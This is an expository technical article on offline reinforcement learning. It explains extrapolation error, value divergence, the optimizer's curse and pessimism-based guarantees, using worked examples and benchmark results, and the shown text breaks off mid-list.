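# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and the problem of exploited value errors

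## Reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of past experience. Even with good data, the agent can end up far worse than the policy that produced the data, while its own value estimates climb. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained a standard algorithm on a million steps recorded from a trained agent in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The new agent quickly took up actions the trained agent would not have chosen, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019)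 found that the algorithms of the time did worse on Atari video games than the single policy that generated their training data.

People want offline learning despite this because ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and the errors can do serious harm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the standard tutorial, gives medicine as an example. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat patients and would not allow a partly trained one to do so, but hospitals hold long records of what doctors did and how the patients fared. Driving raises the same difficulty. A kitchen robot can practice safely, but it would need an enormous amount of practice to cope with every home, and offline learning would let it reuse data recorded while learning other tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds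 the examples of a central bank that cannot experiment with interest rates and a firm that inherits ten years of sales logs and wants a better pricing rule. Older papers call the field batch reinforcement learning.

### Rewards, returns and values

At each step the agent is in a state *s*, a description of its situation, and takes an action *a*. The environment returns a numerical reward *r* and a next state *s′*. For Hopper, the state consists of the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and an action sets the forces at those joints. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

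The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-function gives the expected return of a single choice. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. Since everything after the first step is itself a return, the Q-function satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

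Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here *a′* is the action the policy picks in the next state, and the average runs over whatever is left to chance.

A delivery robot at a doorway earns a reward of 2 for going through into a corridor, where it can dock for a reward of 10 or turn back for a reward of 4. Either choice ends the episode, so the Q-values in the corridor are the rewards, 10 and 4. With γ = 0.9, going through the door is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 under a policy that always docks. Under a policy that picks between docking and turning back with equal probability, the average value in the corridor is 7, so going through the door is worth 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3.

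### Critics and actors

An agent that knew the true Q-values could act well by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. In practice it has to estimate them, and in large problems it does so with a neural network called the critic. The critic is trained on transitions, each of which records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. For each transition, the algorithm computes the target r + γ Q(s′, a′) and adjusts the network to move Q(s, a) towards it.

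The target contains one of the critic's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the delivery robot's critic starts at 0 everywhere. The first update at the doorway yields 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, which is too low. Once updates in the corridor have raised the estimate for docking to 10, the next update at the doorway yields 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Bootstrapping spreads correct values backwards from the rewards, and it can spread wrong values too.

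Q-learning, one of the two families of algorithms that matter here, uses the highest-scoring next action in its target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

Q-learning needs no separate policy, since the policy is to take the action with the highest score. Finding that action is easy when the choices are a handful of joystick moves, but impractical when an action is a list of continuous forces, because there are infinitely many candidates to score. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the actor, which outputs the action. Training alternates between the actor and the scoring network, called the critic. The critic learns to score the actor's current behavior, with a target that uses the actor's own choice of *a′*, and then the actor shifts its output in whatever direction raises the critic's score. Rewards reach the actor only through the critic, so if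 the critic overrates an action, training pushes the actor towards it.

### What changes when the data stop growing

An offline dataset is a fixed collection of transitions. The behavior policy, π_b, is the policy that produced it, which may be a trained agent, a hospital's doctors, or a mixture that can't be reconstructed. The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs that have positive probability under the data distribution. An action is out of distribution in a given state if it never or almost never appears there in the dataset. If no doctor in the records gave a high dose of a drug to patients with failing kidneys, that dose is out of distribution for those patients, though it may be common for others. With continuous actions, hardly any action recurs exactly, so in practice an action counts as in distribution if the data contain something similar.

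The Bellman equation does not obviously rule out learning from a fixed dataset. Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it can in principle learn about one policy from the actions of another, and online agents routinely store old transitions in a buffer and train on them again. Levine and colleagues observe that such an algorithm becomes offline if the buffer is filled with the dataset and no new steps are collected. But an online agent's buffer mostly holds the actions of its own recent versions, and the agent keeps adding to it.

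Suppose the delivery robot's critic wrongly rates turning back at 30. An online agent turns back, collects 4, and stores the transition, and later updates pull the 30 down towards 4 until docking has the top score again. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that online overestimates can even help, since they lead the agent to explore states it knows little about. Now suppose the agent has only a log in which every robot docked. No transition records turning back, so no update has a reward that would correct the 30, and a policy that maximizes the critic turns back every time. This is extrapolation error, an error in the value of a state and action that the data do not cover.

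Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect by training two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of Hopper data. One agent's actions generated the data, while the other agent only learned from it. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Poor data cannot explain the gap, because both agents had identical data. The gap arose because the data corrected the acting agent's mistakes but not the passive agent's.

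Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To beat the behavior policy, a learned policy must act differently from it, and each difference moves the agent towards actions for which the data provide less evidence. A dataset can also lack good behavior altogether, in which case no algorithm can be relied on to find it. Most work on offline RL therefore assumes adequate coverage, meaning that the data represent the states and actions a good policy would visit well enough to learn from.

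### Behavioral cloning

The simplest way to avoid value errors is not to learn a value function. Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the recorded action from the state. It does not use rewards, and it has no critic whose errors the policy could exploit.

In cloning, small mistakes compound. Levine and colleagues restate a known bound for the favorable case in which every recorded action is optimal. If the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε. One mistake may take the agent to a state unlike any in the data, where the error rate ε no longer applies and it may keep erring until the end. If the learner could visit those states and be told the correct actions there, the bound would grow only as Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are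 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring a constant. These are worst cases, and real clones often do much better.

The larger limitation is that a cloned policy aims to reproduce the behavior policy, including its faults. Discarding the worst episodes before cloning helps, but it cannot combine the good parts of different episodes. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*. If some recorded trips run from A to B and others from B to C, an agent can learn to travel from A to C although no trip in the data does so. Learning values makes this possible because the reward at C raises the value of B, and bootstrapping then raises the value of A.

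So an offline RL method has to beat cloning, since otherwise it has gained nothing from its value function. This is hard to do. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method based on pessimism, the deliberate use of low value estimates where data are thin, and highlights that this method alone outperformed cloning on several datasets collected from people.

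### D4RL and its score

Most of those comparisons use D4RL, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator used only for testing. The benchmark includes simulators because a new policy will choose actions that the dataset does not contain, which makes the policy hard to evaluate from the dataset alone.

The tasks that recur most often in the literature involve three simulated walking robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For each of them D4RL offers several grades of data:

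- "random" data come from an untrained policy;
- "medium" data come from an agent whose training the researchers stopped early;
- "medium-replay" data are everything that agent stored on its way to the medium level;
- "medium-expert" data mix suboptimal and expert behavior in equal amounts.

Other tasks include mazes that call for stitching, simulated driving, and a robot hand with only 25 human demonstrations per task.

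To make results comparable across tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale the return that a policy actually earns in the simulator:

normalized score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random and 100 matches a reference expert. If random play earns 20 and the expert 3,020, a policy that earns 1,520 scores 50. A policy that beats the expert scores above 100. The expert score comes from a trained agent for the walking robots, a hand-designed controller in the simpler mazes, and an estimate of the best possible score in the harder ones.

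Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark, but that the software behind its datasets is no longer maintained. They regenerated many of its tasks on current versions of the software and built new datasets for the walking robots with stronger experts. Their Walker2d expert's return is 1.49 times that of D4RL's expert, so a score of 100 on the new data means a considerably better walker, and scores on the two scales should not be mixed.

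Their baseline runs compare behavior cloning with four methods that learn a value function, including conservative Q-learning. The table gives the normalized score for behavior cloning and the range of scores for the other four methods.

| Dataset | Cloning | Best of the four | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze ("play" data) | 20.0 | 86.7 | 20.7 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 56.9 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
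| Robot hand hammering a nail, expert data | 131.5 | 133.4 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data (new dataset) | 105.6 | 108.5 | 50.0 |

In the maze, where it helps to stitch together parts of different trajectories, a value function can more than quadruple the score. On expert data, it can improve the score only a little but can lower it a great deal. On the human data, conservative Q-learning did worse against cloning than in the 2020 results. It beat cloning on only one of the four robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door, by 8.0 to 6.0. Younis and colleagues used a different implementation, so their results don't refute the earlier finding, but they suggest that the advantage is fragile.

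Each figure is the average over three runs of the score at the best checkpoint, the one whose policy scored highest in the simulator. Someone with only logged data could not identify that checkpoint, and choosing it this way overstates the performance of any method whose policy improves and then collapses. Fu and colleagues had worried about a similar problem, tuning settings through repeated tests in the simulator, and they set aside separate tasks for tuning so that the final scores would better reflect a truly offline setting.

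## How values go wrong for actions missing from the data

A neural network outputs a number for any input, so a critic assigns values even to actions that never appear in the dataset. During training, when the policy picks an unfamiliar action *a′* in the next state, Q(s′, a′) and its error become part of the target for a state and action that the data do cover. Fujimoto and colleagues, who named this problem extrapolation error, trace it to three sources.

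### Where the error comes from

The most obvious source of value error is missing data. If the dataset lacks a state-action pair, its value estimate depends on how much similar data there is and how well the network generalizes from it. Without similar data, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

Model bias arises when chance affects what happens next. The target should average over all the next states an action can lead to, but the dataset contains only the ones that were recorded. If a delivery robot's shortcut fails one time in ten, and the log contains two attempts that both succeeded, the critic learns the value of a shortcut that never fails, because the data contain the action but too few times.

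Training mismatch arises because sampling the dataset uniformly weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the data, rather than how often the policy encounters it. A policy that spends most of its time in situations that make up a thousandth of the data therefore relies on value estimates that hardly affected the training loss. Reweighting the data towards the policy's own behavior can help, but only if the data contain that behavior.

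Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when values are stored in a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the correct values for a slightly different environment, in which every missing action ends the episode with a reward equal to the action's initial value in the table. Missing actions therefore look poor if the table starts at 0 and true values are positive, and they may look like the best choice if it starts at 1,000. Either way, their values never change during training. In a neural network they can change, because every update changes the weights used to compute the values of all actions, including missing ones.

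### Hopper and HalfCheetah

The Hopper experiments in the previous section are part of a set of three. In each, Fujimoto and colleagues used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic algorithm, to train an offline agent on data from another DDPG agent.

| Dataset | How the researchers made it | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Stored everything an agent did over a million steps of training, with strong random noise on its actions | Performed poorly, with highly unstable value estimates |
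| Concurrent | Trained both agents side by side on the acting agent's steps, with mild noise | Lagged far behind in every trial, with diverging estimates |
| Imitation | Recorded a million steps from a trained agent | Took up actions the expert would not take and failed to learn, with rapidly diverging estimates |

The researchers also ran the offline policies in the simulator to estimate their true values, which makes the critic's error visible directly.

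The final-buffer result casts the most doubt on solving the problem with broader data. Fujimoto and colleagues added strong noise to get a diverse set of states and actions, but the offline agent still did significantly worse than the agent that had produced the data. Expert data are no safer, because experts rarely make mistakes, so their data contain little evidence that mistakes are bad.

The Atari agents in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* failed in a similar way, even though they had only a few actions to choose from. They learned from 10 million transitions collected by one partially trained agent. Agarwal and colleagues had reported in the same year that standard algorithms could do about as well offline as online, but they had used an agent's whole training history of 50 million steps. This history came from many successive policies, good and bad, so it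 covered far more behavior than data from a single policy.

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) tested soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard actor-critic algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah. The trained policy's returns were negative, while the critic's estimates were so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. The critic still overestimated returns when they repeated the test with more of the expert's data.

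They also traced how errors spread in a small grid world. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom left, but the data came from a policy that headed for the bottom right with a few random moves. Under ordinary Q-learning, large errors spread from the parts of the grid that the data barely covered into the parts it covered well.

### How an error grows

Kumar and colleagues describe this spread with a recursion. Let Q* be the true value function of the best possible policy, and let Qₖ be the critic after round *k* of Q-learning. Two quantities matter:

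- ζₖ(s, a) = |Qₖ(s, a) − Q*(s, a)|, the total error after round *k*;
- δₖ(s, a), the distance between Qₖ(s, a) and the target that the critic was supposed to match in that round.

Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max average ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

with the maximum over all next actions *a′* and the average over next states *s′*. Each round adds its own new error to the discounted worst error from the round before. Kumar and colleagues expect δₖ to be high for out-of-distribution actions, since training never directly reduces the error there. If δₖ never exceeds some fixed size δ, the total error cannot end up above δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the error of a single round.

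The worst case can happen even with one state and two actions, waiting and pressing a button. Both actions lead back to the same state and the reward is always 0, so both have a true value of 0. The dataset contains only waiting. The critic learns the value of waiting from the target 0 + 0.99 × (the higher of its scores for the two actions).

First, suppose the network always scores pressing 0.5 above waiting. If waiting starts at 0, the first update raises its score to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, the second to about 0.985, and the hundredth to about 31.4. It settles at 49.5, because 0.99 × (49.5 + 0.5) = 49.5. Pressing then scores 50, which is the limit δ/(1 − γ) for δ = 0.5. The critic now matches its target on every transition in the dataset, so its training loss is zero, but its estimate for waiting is wrong by 49.5 even though that action appears thousands of times in the dataset.

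If the network instead scores pressing 5% above waiting, each update multiplies the value of waiting by 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395, so the value grows by 3.95% per update and never settles. Starting from 1, it passes 48 after 100 updates and 250 million after 500. The value grows only if pressing scores more than about 1.01% above waiting, because 0.99 × 1.0101 ≈ 1. At 1%, each update multiplies the value by 0.9999, so it slowly shrinks towards 0.

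*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network's error would grow in proportion to its values. Because networks generalize, an update that raises the score of a recorded action also raises the scores of other actions, sometimes by more. If the score of the action in the target rises by more than the recorded action's score, even after discounting, the update widens the gap it was meant to close, and the next update is larger still. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. In the example above, every rise of 1 in the score of waiting raises the score of pressing by 1.05, and the discounted rise, 0.99 × 1.05, is more than 1.

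For a whole dataset, the corresponding test is whether the largest eigenvalue is positive for a matrix that records how strongly an update at each recorded state-action pair affects the value estimates at the other pairs and at the actions used in the targets. When Yue and colleagues varied the discount factor on D4RL tasks, positive values coincided with divergence. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would diverge at step 605, and the network collapsed there. The growth need not be exponential, as it was in the example. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, their theory predicts that the estimates of a three-layer network grow with the cube of training time, and their measurements agree. The analysis leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most practical algorithms use to compute targets, so it describes a somewhat less stable system than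 those used in practice.

### Three errors that look similar

The HalfCheetah failure differs from overfitting, though Kumar and colleagues grant that it looks similar at first glance. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples from the same source, and more examples usually help. More transitions from the same expert, however, mostly show the same actions again. In the button example, a million more recordings of waiting would leave the 49.5 unchanged, and testing the critic on recordings held back from training would not reveal the error.

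Another possible cause is the upward bias from taking a maximum over noisy estimates, which Thrun and Schwartz described in 1993. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so on average it is 0.5 too high, although neither estimate is biased. This also happens in online learning and for actions that the data cover. Double Q-learning counters it by choosing the action with one estimate and scoring it with another, so that an overestimate in the first does not carry over into the target.

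Extrapolation error is separate from this bias but interacts with it. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error need not be positive, but that maximization turns it into persistent overestimation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent tutorial, also distinguishes the two problems. It explains that the maximum selects optimistic errors in any setting, and that in offline learning the selected action may also lie outside the data. A second estimate helps less in that case, because two networks trained on the same data lack examples of the same actions and may extrapolate to them in the same way.

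A wrongly specified reward can also produce an agent with impressive scores and bad behavior. The delivery robot mistakenly estimated a value of 30 for turning back, and it would collect less than that if it tried. But if the designers had mistakenly set the reward for turning back to 30, the robot would collect 30 every time, and more experience would confirm the estimate. Extrapolation error therefore appears as a gap between predicted and collected reward, and a perfect critic has no such gap even when the reward function is bad.

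### The tandem experiments

The explanation so far relies heavily on bootstrapping. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much of the problem bootstrapping explains. Their design extends the concurrent Hopper experiment and is called tandem learning, after the bicycle on which two riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. An active agent plays a game and learns, while a passive agent with its own random starting weights trains on the same batches in the same order. Both agents used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks that already includes the double Q-learning correction.

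Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active agent. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions were less closely related. After 100 million steps, they disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. Strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 games, so it cannot fully explain the failures. A small error in the value of a rarely seen action is enough to mislead the agent if it gives the wrong action the highest value.

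To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the passive agent's targets with the active agent's targets. The passive agent's overestimation disappeared, but its performance hardly improved, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it.

In a stricter variant of the experiment, the researchers trained an agent, copied it, froze the original, and let the copy continue training passively on data that the original generated. The copy started with good weights and learned from its own policy's data, yet its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. It collapsed just as badly when the researchers removed the maximum from the target by using SARSA, which bootstraps from the next action actually taken. It also collapsed when they removed bootstrapping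 altogether and trained the network to predict the returns that had followed each action. In these runs the network learned accurate values for the behavior in the data, but its estimates for atypical actions were poor, and occasional overestimates among them were enough to ruin the policy.

What did help was better evidence about the neglected actions:

- When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent closed more of the gap.
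- A larger store of past data slowed the decline, but mostly did not prevent it.
- When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and with half it vanished.

Additional training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Ostrovski and colleagues offer the working conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something else, such as strong regularization, stabilizes it. Their evidence comes mostly from one family of algorithms on Atari. But the experiments do show that a critic can mislead a policy even when the critic's training has no feedback loop, which accounts of diverging value estimates tend to obscure.

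### Values that keep rising past the edge of the data

If bootstrapping only amplifies errors, the original error has to come from how the network generalizes. For continuous actions, *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes it to the way networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, tend to become linear outside the range of their training data. If the predicted value is rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising beyond it. Suppose a robot's log contains forces up to 60% of the maximum, and stronger pushes worked better within that range. The network will tend to predict that a push at full force is best, even if it would knock the robot over.

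One test of this on D4RL used critics trained with SARSA, so that no unseen action entered a target, and then searched for the actions those critics scored highest. On Hopper's "medium" data, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible, while the top-scored actions averaged 0.95. The figures were 0.84 and 0.99 for a robot hand turning a pen, and 0.81 and 0.98 for a very large maze. In each case, the maximization chose actions close to the limit of what the robot could do. On this account, an unseen action that lies between recorded ones is less of a concern, because the data on either side constrain its value.

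Yue and colleagues had also seen the chosen actions drift to the extremes, and they recommended layer normalization, which rescales the output of each hidden layer. In their experiments it stopped divergence and helped greatly when data were scarce. With 1% of the usual data for the walking robots, it raised conservative Q-learning's total over nine tasks from 50 points to 300. But in the 2025 measurements, layer normalization barely changed the top-scored action. On Hopper, the action's size fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. Normalization limits how high the estimates can go, so the second button example becomes something like the first. The values stop growing, but the critic may still give the highest score to the action that nobody tried.

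### Long tasks and learned simulators

Other recent work, by contrast, finds serious value errors where no action is missing. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four hard simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed test goals that might require going beyond the data. Four standard offline methods, one of them a form of cloning, often stopped improving far below full success, and all four failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving several cubes one after another. A network 35 times larger did not solve the problem for the strongest of the value-based methods they tried it on.

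Park and colleagues suspected that the length of the tasks was the cause, and tested this on a toy problem that works like a combination lock with hundreds or thousands of positions in a row. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data cover all positions and both actions uniformly, so extrapolation to unseen actions plays no part. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version whose target adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate, so it bootstraps 64 times less often. Both matched their targets about equally well, but the values from ordinary Q-learning were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Longer targets also improved results on many of the robot tasks.

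This is consistent with the tandem result because the two studies removed different things. Ostrovski and colleagues removed the harmful bootstrapping, and the agent still failed on narrow data. Park and colleagues found that an agent trained with bootstrapping still failed over long tasks even when the data was no longer narrow. Missing actions and repeated bootstrapping can therefore each do damage alone. The newer result is evidence against attributing every failure of an offline critic to unseen actions, and against expecting enough data of the right kind to make the remaining errors harmless.

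One way to avoid bootstrapping is to learn a model of the environment and train the policy inside it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that a model learned from a static dataset is not accurate everywhere, and that its errors compound as it makes predictions from its own earlier predictions. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem comparison on 31 tasks using DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on imagined experience from a learned model. The offline agents again did worse than the agent that collected the data, because their policies exploited inaccuracies in the model that no real experience corrected.

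In a simple maze, the data contained a median of 650 visits to the places along the active agent's route. The medians were 54.5 and 37 along the routes of the two offline agents, neither of which reached the goal. Once an offline agent entered unfamiliar territory, its model's predictions got worse, which made its actions worse and led it further off course. Giving the offline agents a model equivalent to the active agent's did not fully remove the performance gap, so the policy contributes to the failure as well as the model. Adding a small amount of real experience helped most. An agent that collected new data when its model's errors were high matched the active agent with extra interaction equal to 6% of its offline dataset.

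## Why overestimates do more harm than underestimates

A critic is wrong about the values of many actions, overestimating some and underestimating others. Overestimates do more harm because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If the critic underestimates one good action, the agent can often take another that is nearly as good, but if it badly overestimates a single poor action, the agent takes that action.

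Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a theorem about this asymmetry. It holds for any choice made by maximizing an estimate, inside or outside reinforcement learning. Let f(x) be the true value of option *x* and g(x) its estimated value. Let x* be the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. The regret, f(x*) − f(x̂), is how much the chooser loses by trusting the estimates. Then

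regret ≤ inf { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] } + sup { g(x) − f(x) }

The infimum (inf) is the smallest value of the expression in the first pair of brackets across all options, and the supremum (sup) is the largest overestimate across all options.

The proof starts with any option *x*. Since x̂ has the highest estimate, g(x̂) ≥ g(x). The true value of x̂ falls short of g(x̂) by at most the supremum, so f(x̂) ≥ g(x) − sup. The regret is therefore at most f(x*) − g(x) + sup, and f(x*) − g(x) is the sum of the two terms in square brackets. This bound holds for every *x*, including the one that makes the sum smallest.

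The infimum is small if at least one near-optimal option is not underestimated by much, even if all the others are badly underestimated. But the supremum is small only if no option is overestimated by much.

Suppose a delivery robot has 100 routes to choose from. One is worth 10, another is worth 9, and the other 98 are worth 2 each. If an estimate is correct for the route worth 9 and 50 too low for all the others, the robot takes the route worth 9 and gets 1 less than the best route would give. If a second estimate is correct for 99 routes and 9 too high for one of the routes worth 2, the robot takes that route, because its estimated value is 11, and gets 8 less than the best route would give. The average error is 49.5 for the first estimate and 0.09 for the second, so the second would score much better on an ordinary measure of prediction accuracy even though it leads to the larger loss.

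### The optimizer's curse

The upward bias from taking a maximum over noisy estimates affects decisions of every kind. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest example has three alternatives, each with a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that alternative expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 alternatives, the highest estimate averages about 2.04.

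This chooser is disappointed but has no regret, because all three alternatives are equally good. Regret appears when the true values differ and the errors are large enough to change their ranking. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulation, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best of three 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 (first published as 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart, the chooser picks the best 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

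Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior belief about what such alternatives are usually worth and pulls each estimate towards it, moving the noisiest estimates the most. Pessimism also adjusts noisy estimates, but it subtracts an amount from them and so needs no prior.

### One good arm and a hundred lucky ones

A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward. Without a next state, there is no bootstrapping, so any harm comes from action selection alone.

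Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pulls of an arm with a true mean of 1, and one pull each of 100 other arms with a true mean of 0. The noise in every reward has a standard deviation of 1. The good arm's average is then accurate to about 0.01. The estimate for each of the other arms is a single noisy reward, and the highest of those 100 rewards is about 2.5 on average.

| | True mean | Recorded pulls (n) | Typical estimate | Estimate minus 3/√n | Estimate minus 3 |
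|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm | 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | −2.00 |
| Luckiest of the 100 worthless arms | 0 | 1 | 2.51 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

An agent that picks the arm with the highest estimated value chooses a worthless arm almost every time. It picks the good arm only if none of the 100 single rewards from the worthless arms exceeds 1, which happens in about one dataset in 30 million. Subtracting 3/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of times that arm was sampled, reduces the error rate to about one dataset in 280.

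Subtracting 3 from every estimate leaves their order the same, so it doesn't change which one is highest. Buckman and colleagues note that in their theorem, a constant penalty lowers the supremum but raises the infimum by the same amount, so pessimism helps only if it varies with the evidence.

Whether the Bayesian remedy works here depends on the prior. With a prior centered on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lucky estimate of 2.51 shrinks by half to about 1.25, which still ranks above the good arm. A prior fitted to the data would do better. The estimates for the 100 worthless arms vary about as much as they would from noise alone, which is evidence that those arms hardly differ, so the fitted prior would shrink their estimates almost to 0.

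Buckman and colleagues use a similar example with 1,000 arms and rewards of 0 or 1. One arm wins 99% of the time and has 10,000 pulls in the data. Each of the others wins 1% of the time and has one pull. At least one of them almost certainly won its only pull and so has a perfect record.

They grant that this looks contrived, but argue that larger problems resemble it if each policy counts as an arm. An 8 × 8 grid with four moves per square has 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, fixed policies. Good policies are rare among them, and any realistic dataset contains little information about most of the others. An agent that searches all of them for the highest estimate is likely to choose a bad policy that happened to do well in the data. This can happen without neural networks or errors that grow through bootstrapping, though both can make it worse.

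### What a lower bound guarantees

Buckman and colleagues define the pessimism principle as choosing the policy whose worst plausible value, given the data, is highest. It mirrors the optimism principle used for exploration in online learning, where an agent tries whatever might turn out to be best.

The standard way to be pessimistic is to maximize a lower confidence bound, a number that the true value exceeds with high probability. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy, and let L(π) be an estimate that never exceeds V(π). Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the policy that maximizes L. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, split the loss into three parts:

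V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most 0 because π̂ has the highest L. The last bracket is at most 0 because L never exceeds the true value. So

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*)

The loss is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound, no matter how loose the bounds for the other policies are.

In the bandit, if every estimate is within 3/√n of the truth, the good arm's lower bound is at most 0.06 below its true mean, so the penalized choice loses at most 0.06. But the bounds have to hold for all the arms at once, so the multiplier (3 in this case) must grow with the number of arms. A standard formula is √(2 log(k/δ)), where *k* is the number of arms and δ is the probability that any bound fails. With δ at 5%, it gives 3.9 for the example's 101 arms and 5.8 for a million arms. A multiplier of 3 is still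 enough in the example because the good arm has a comfortable lead.

The guarantee also holds when the data contain little information about the best policy. In the version Buckman and colleagues proved, adding each policy's shortfall from the best to the full width of its interval gives a bound on the loss, and the smallest of these bounds applies. If the best policy is worth 10 with an interval of ±20, and another is worth 9 with an interval of ±0.1, the bounds are 40 and 1.2, so the loss is at most 1.2.

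They also compare full pessimism with partial pessimism. Let u(π) be a high-probability limit on the error in a policy's estimated value, and let *c*, between 0 and 1, be the multiplier on the penalty. Then, with high probability,

loss ≤ min { V(π*) − V(π) + (1 + c) u(π) } + (1 − c) max u(π)

With c = 0 there is no penalty, and the bound includes the uncertainty of the least certain policy. Setting c = 1 removes that term but doubles the weight on the uncertainty of the policy in the first term.

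### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

Theorists often measure how well a dataset covers a policy with a ratio called the concentrability coefficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) defines it by dividing how often the policy visits each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data, then taking the largest result. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 100. The error in the policy's estimated value grows with the square root of the coefficient and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this policy may need 100 times as much data to be estimated as accurately as one whose visits match the dataset.

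All-policy coverage means that the coefficient is finite, and preferably small, for every policy the agent might consider. A log of careful driving doesn't provide this, because some policies leave the road and the log contains no off-road data. Single-policy coverage requires the same of the coefficient for only one good policy, such as the careful driver's own. An agent without pessimism needs all-policy coverage, because it might overestimate the value of any uncovered policy and choose it.

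Jin, Yang and Wang explained why, and how far pessimism can go, for decisions that take several steps. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, define an error ι(s, a) at each step, equal to the value that the score of an action should have had, given the estimates for the next step, minus the score it got. A negative ι means an overestimate. They prove that the loss of a learned policy is exactly the sum of three terms:

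- **Spurious correlation** is minus the sum of ι along the path that the learned policy takes.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is the sum of ι along the path that the best policy takes.
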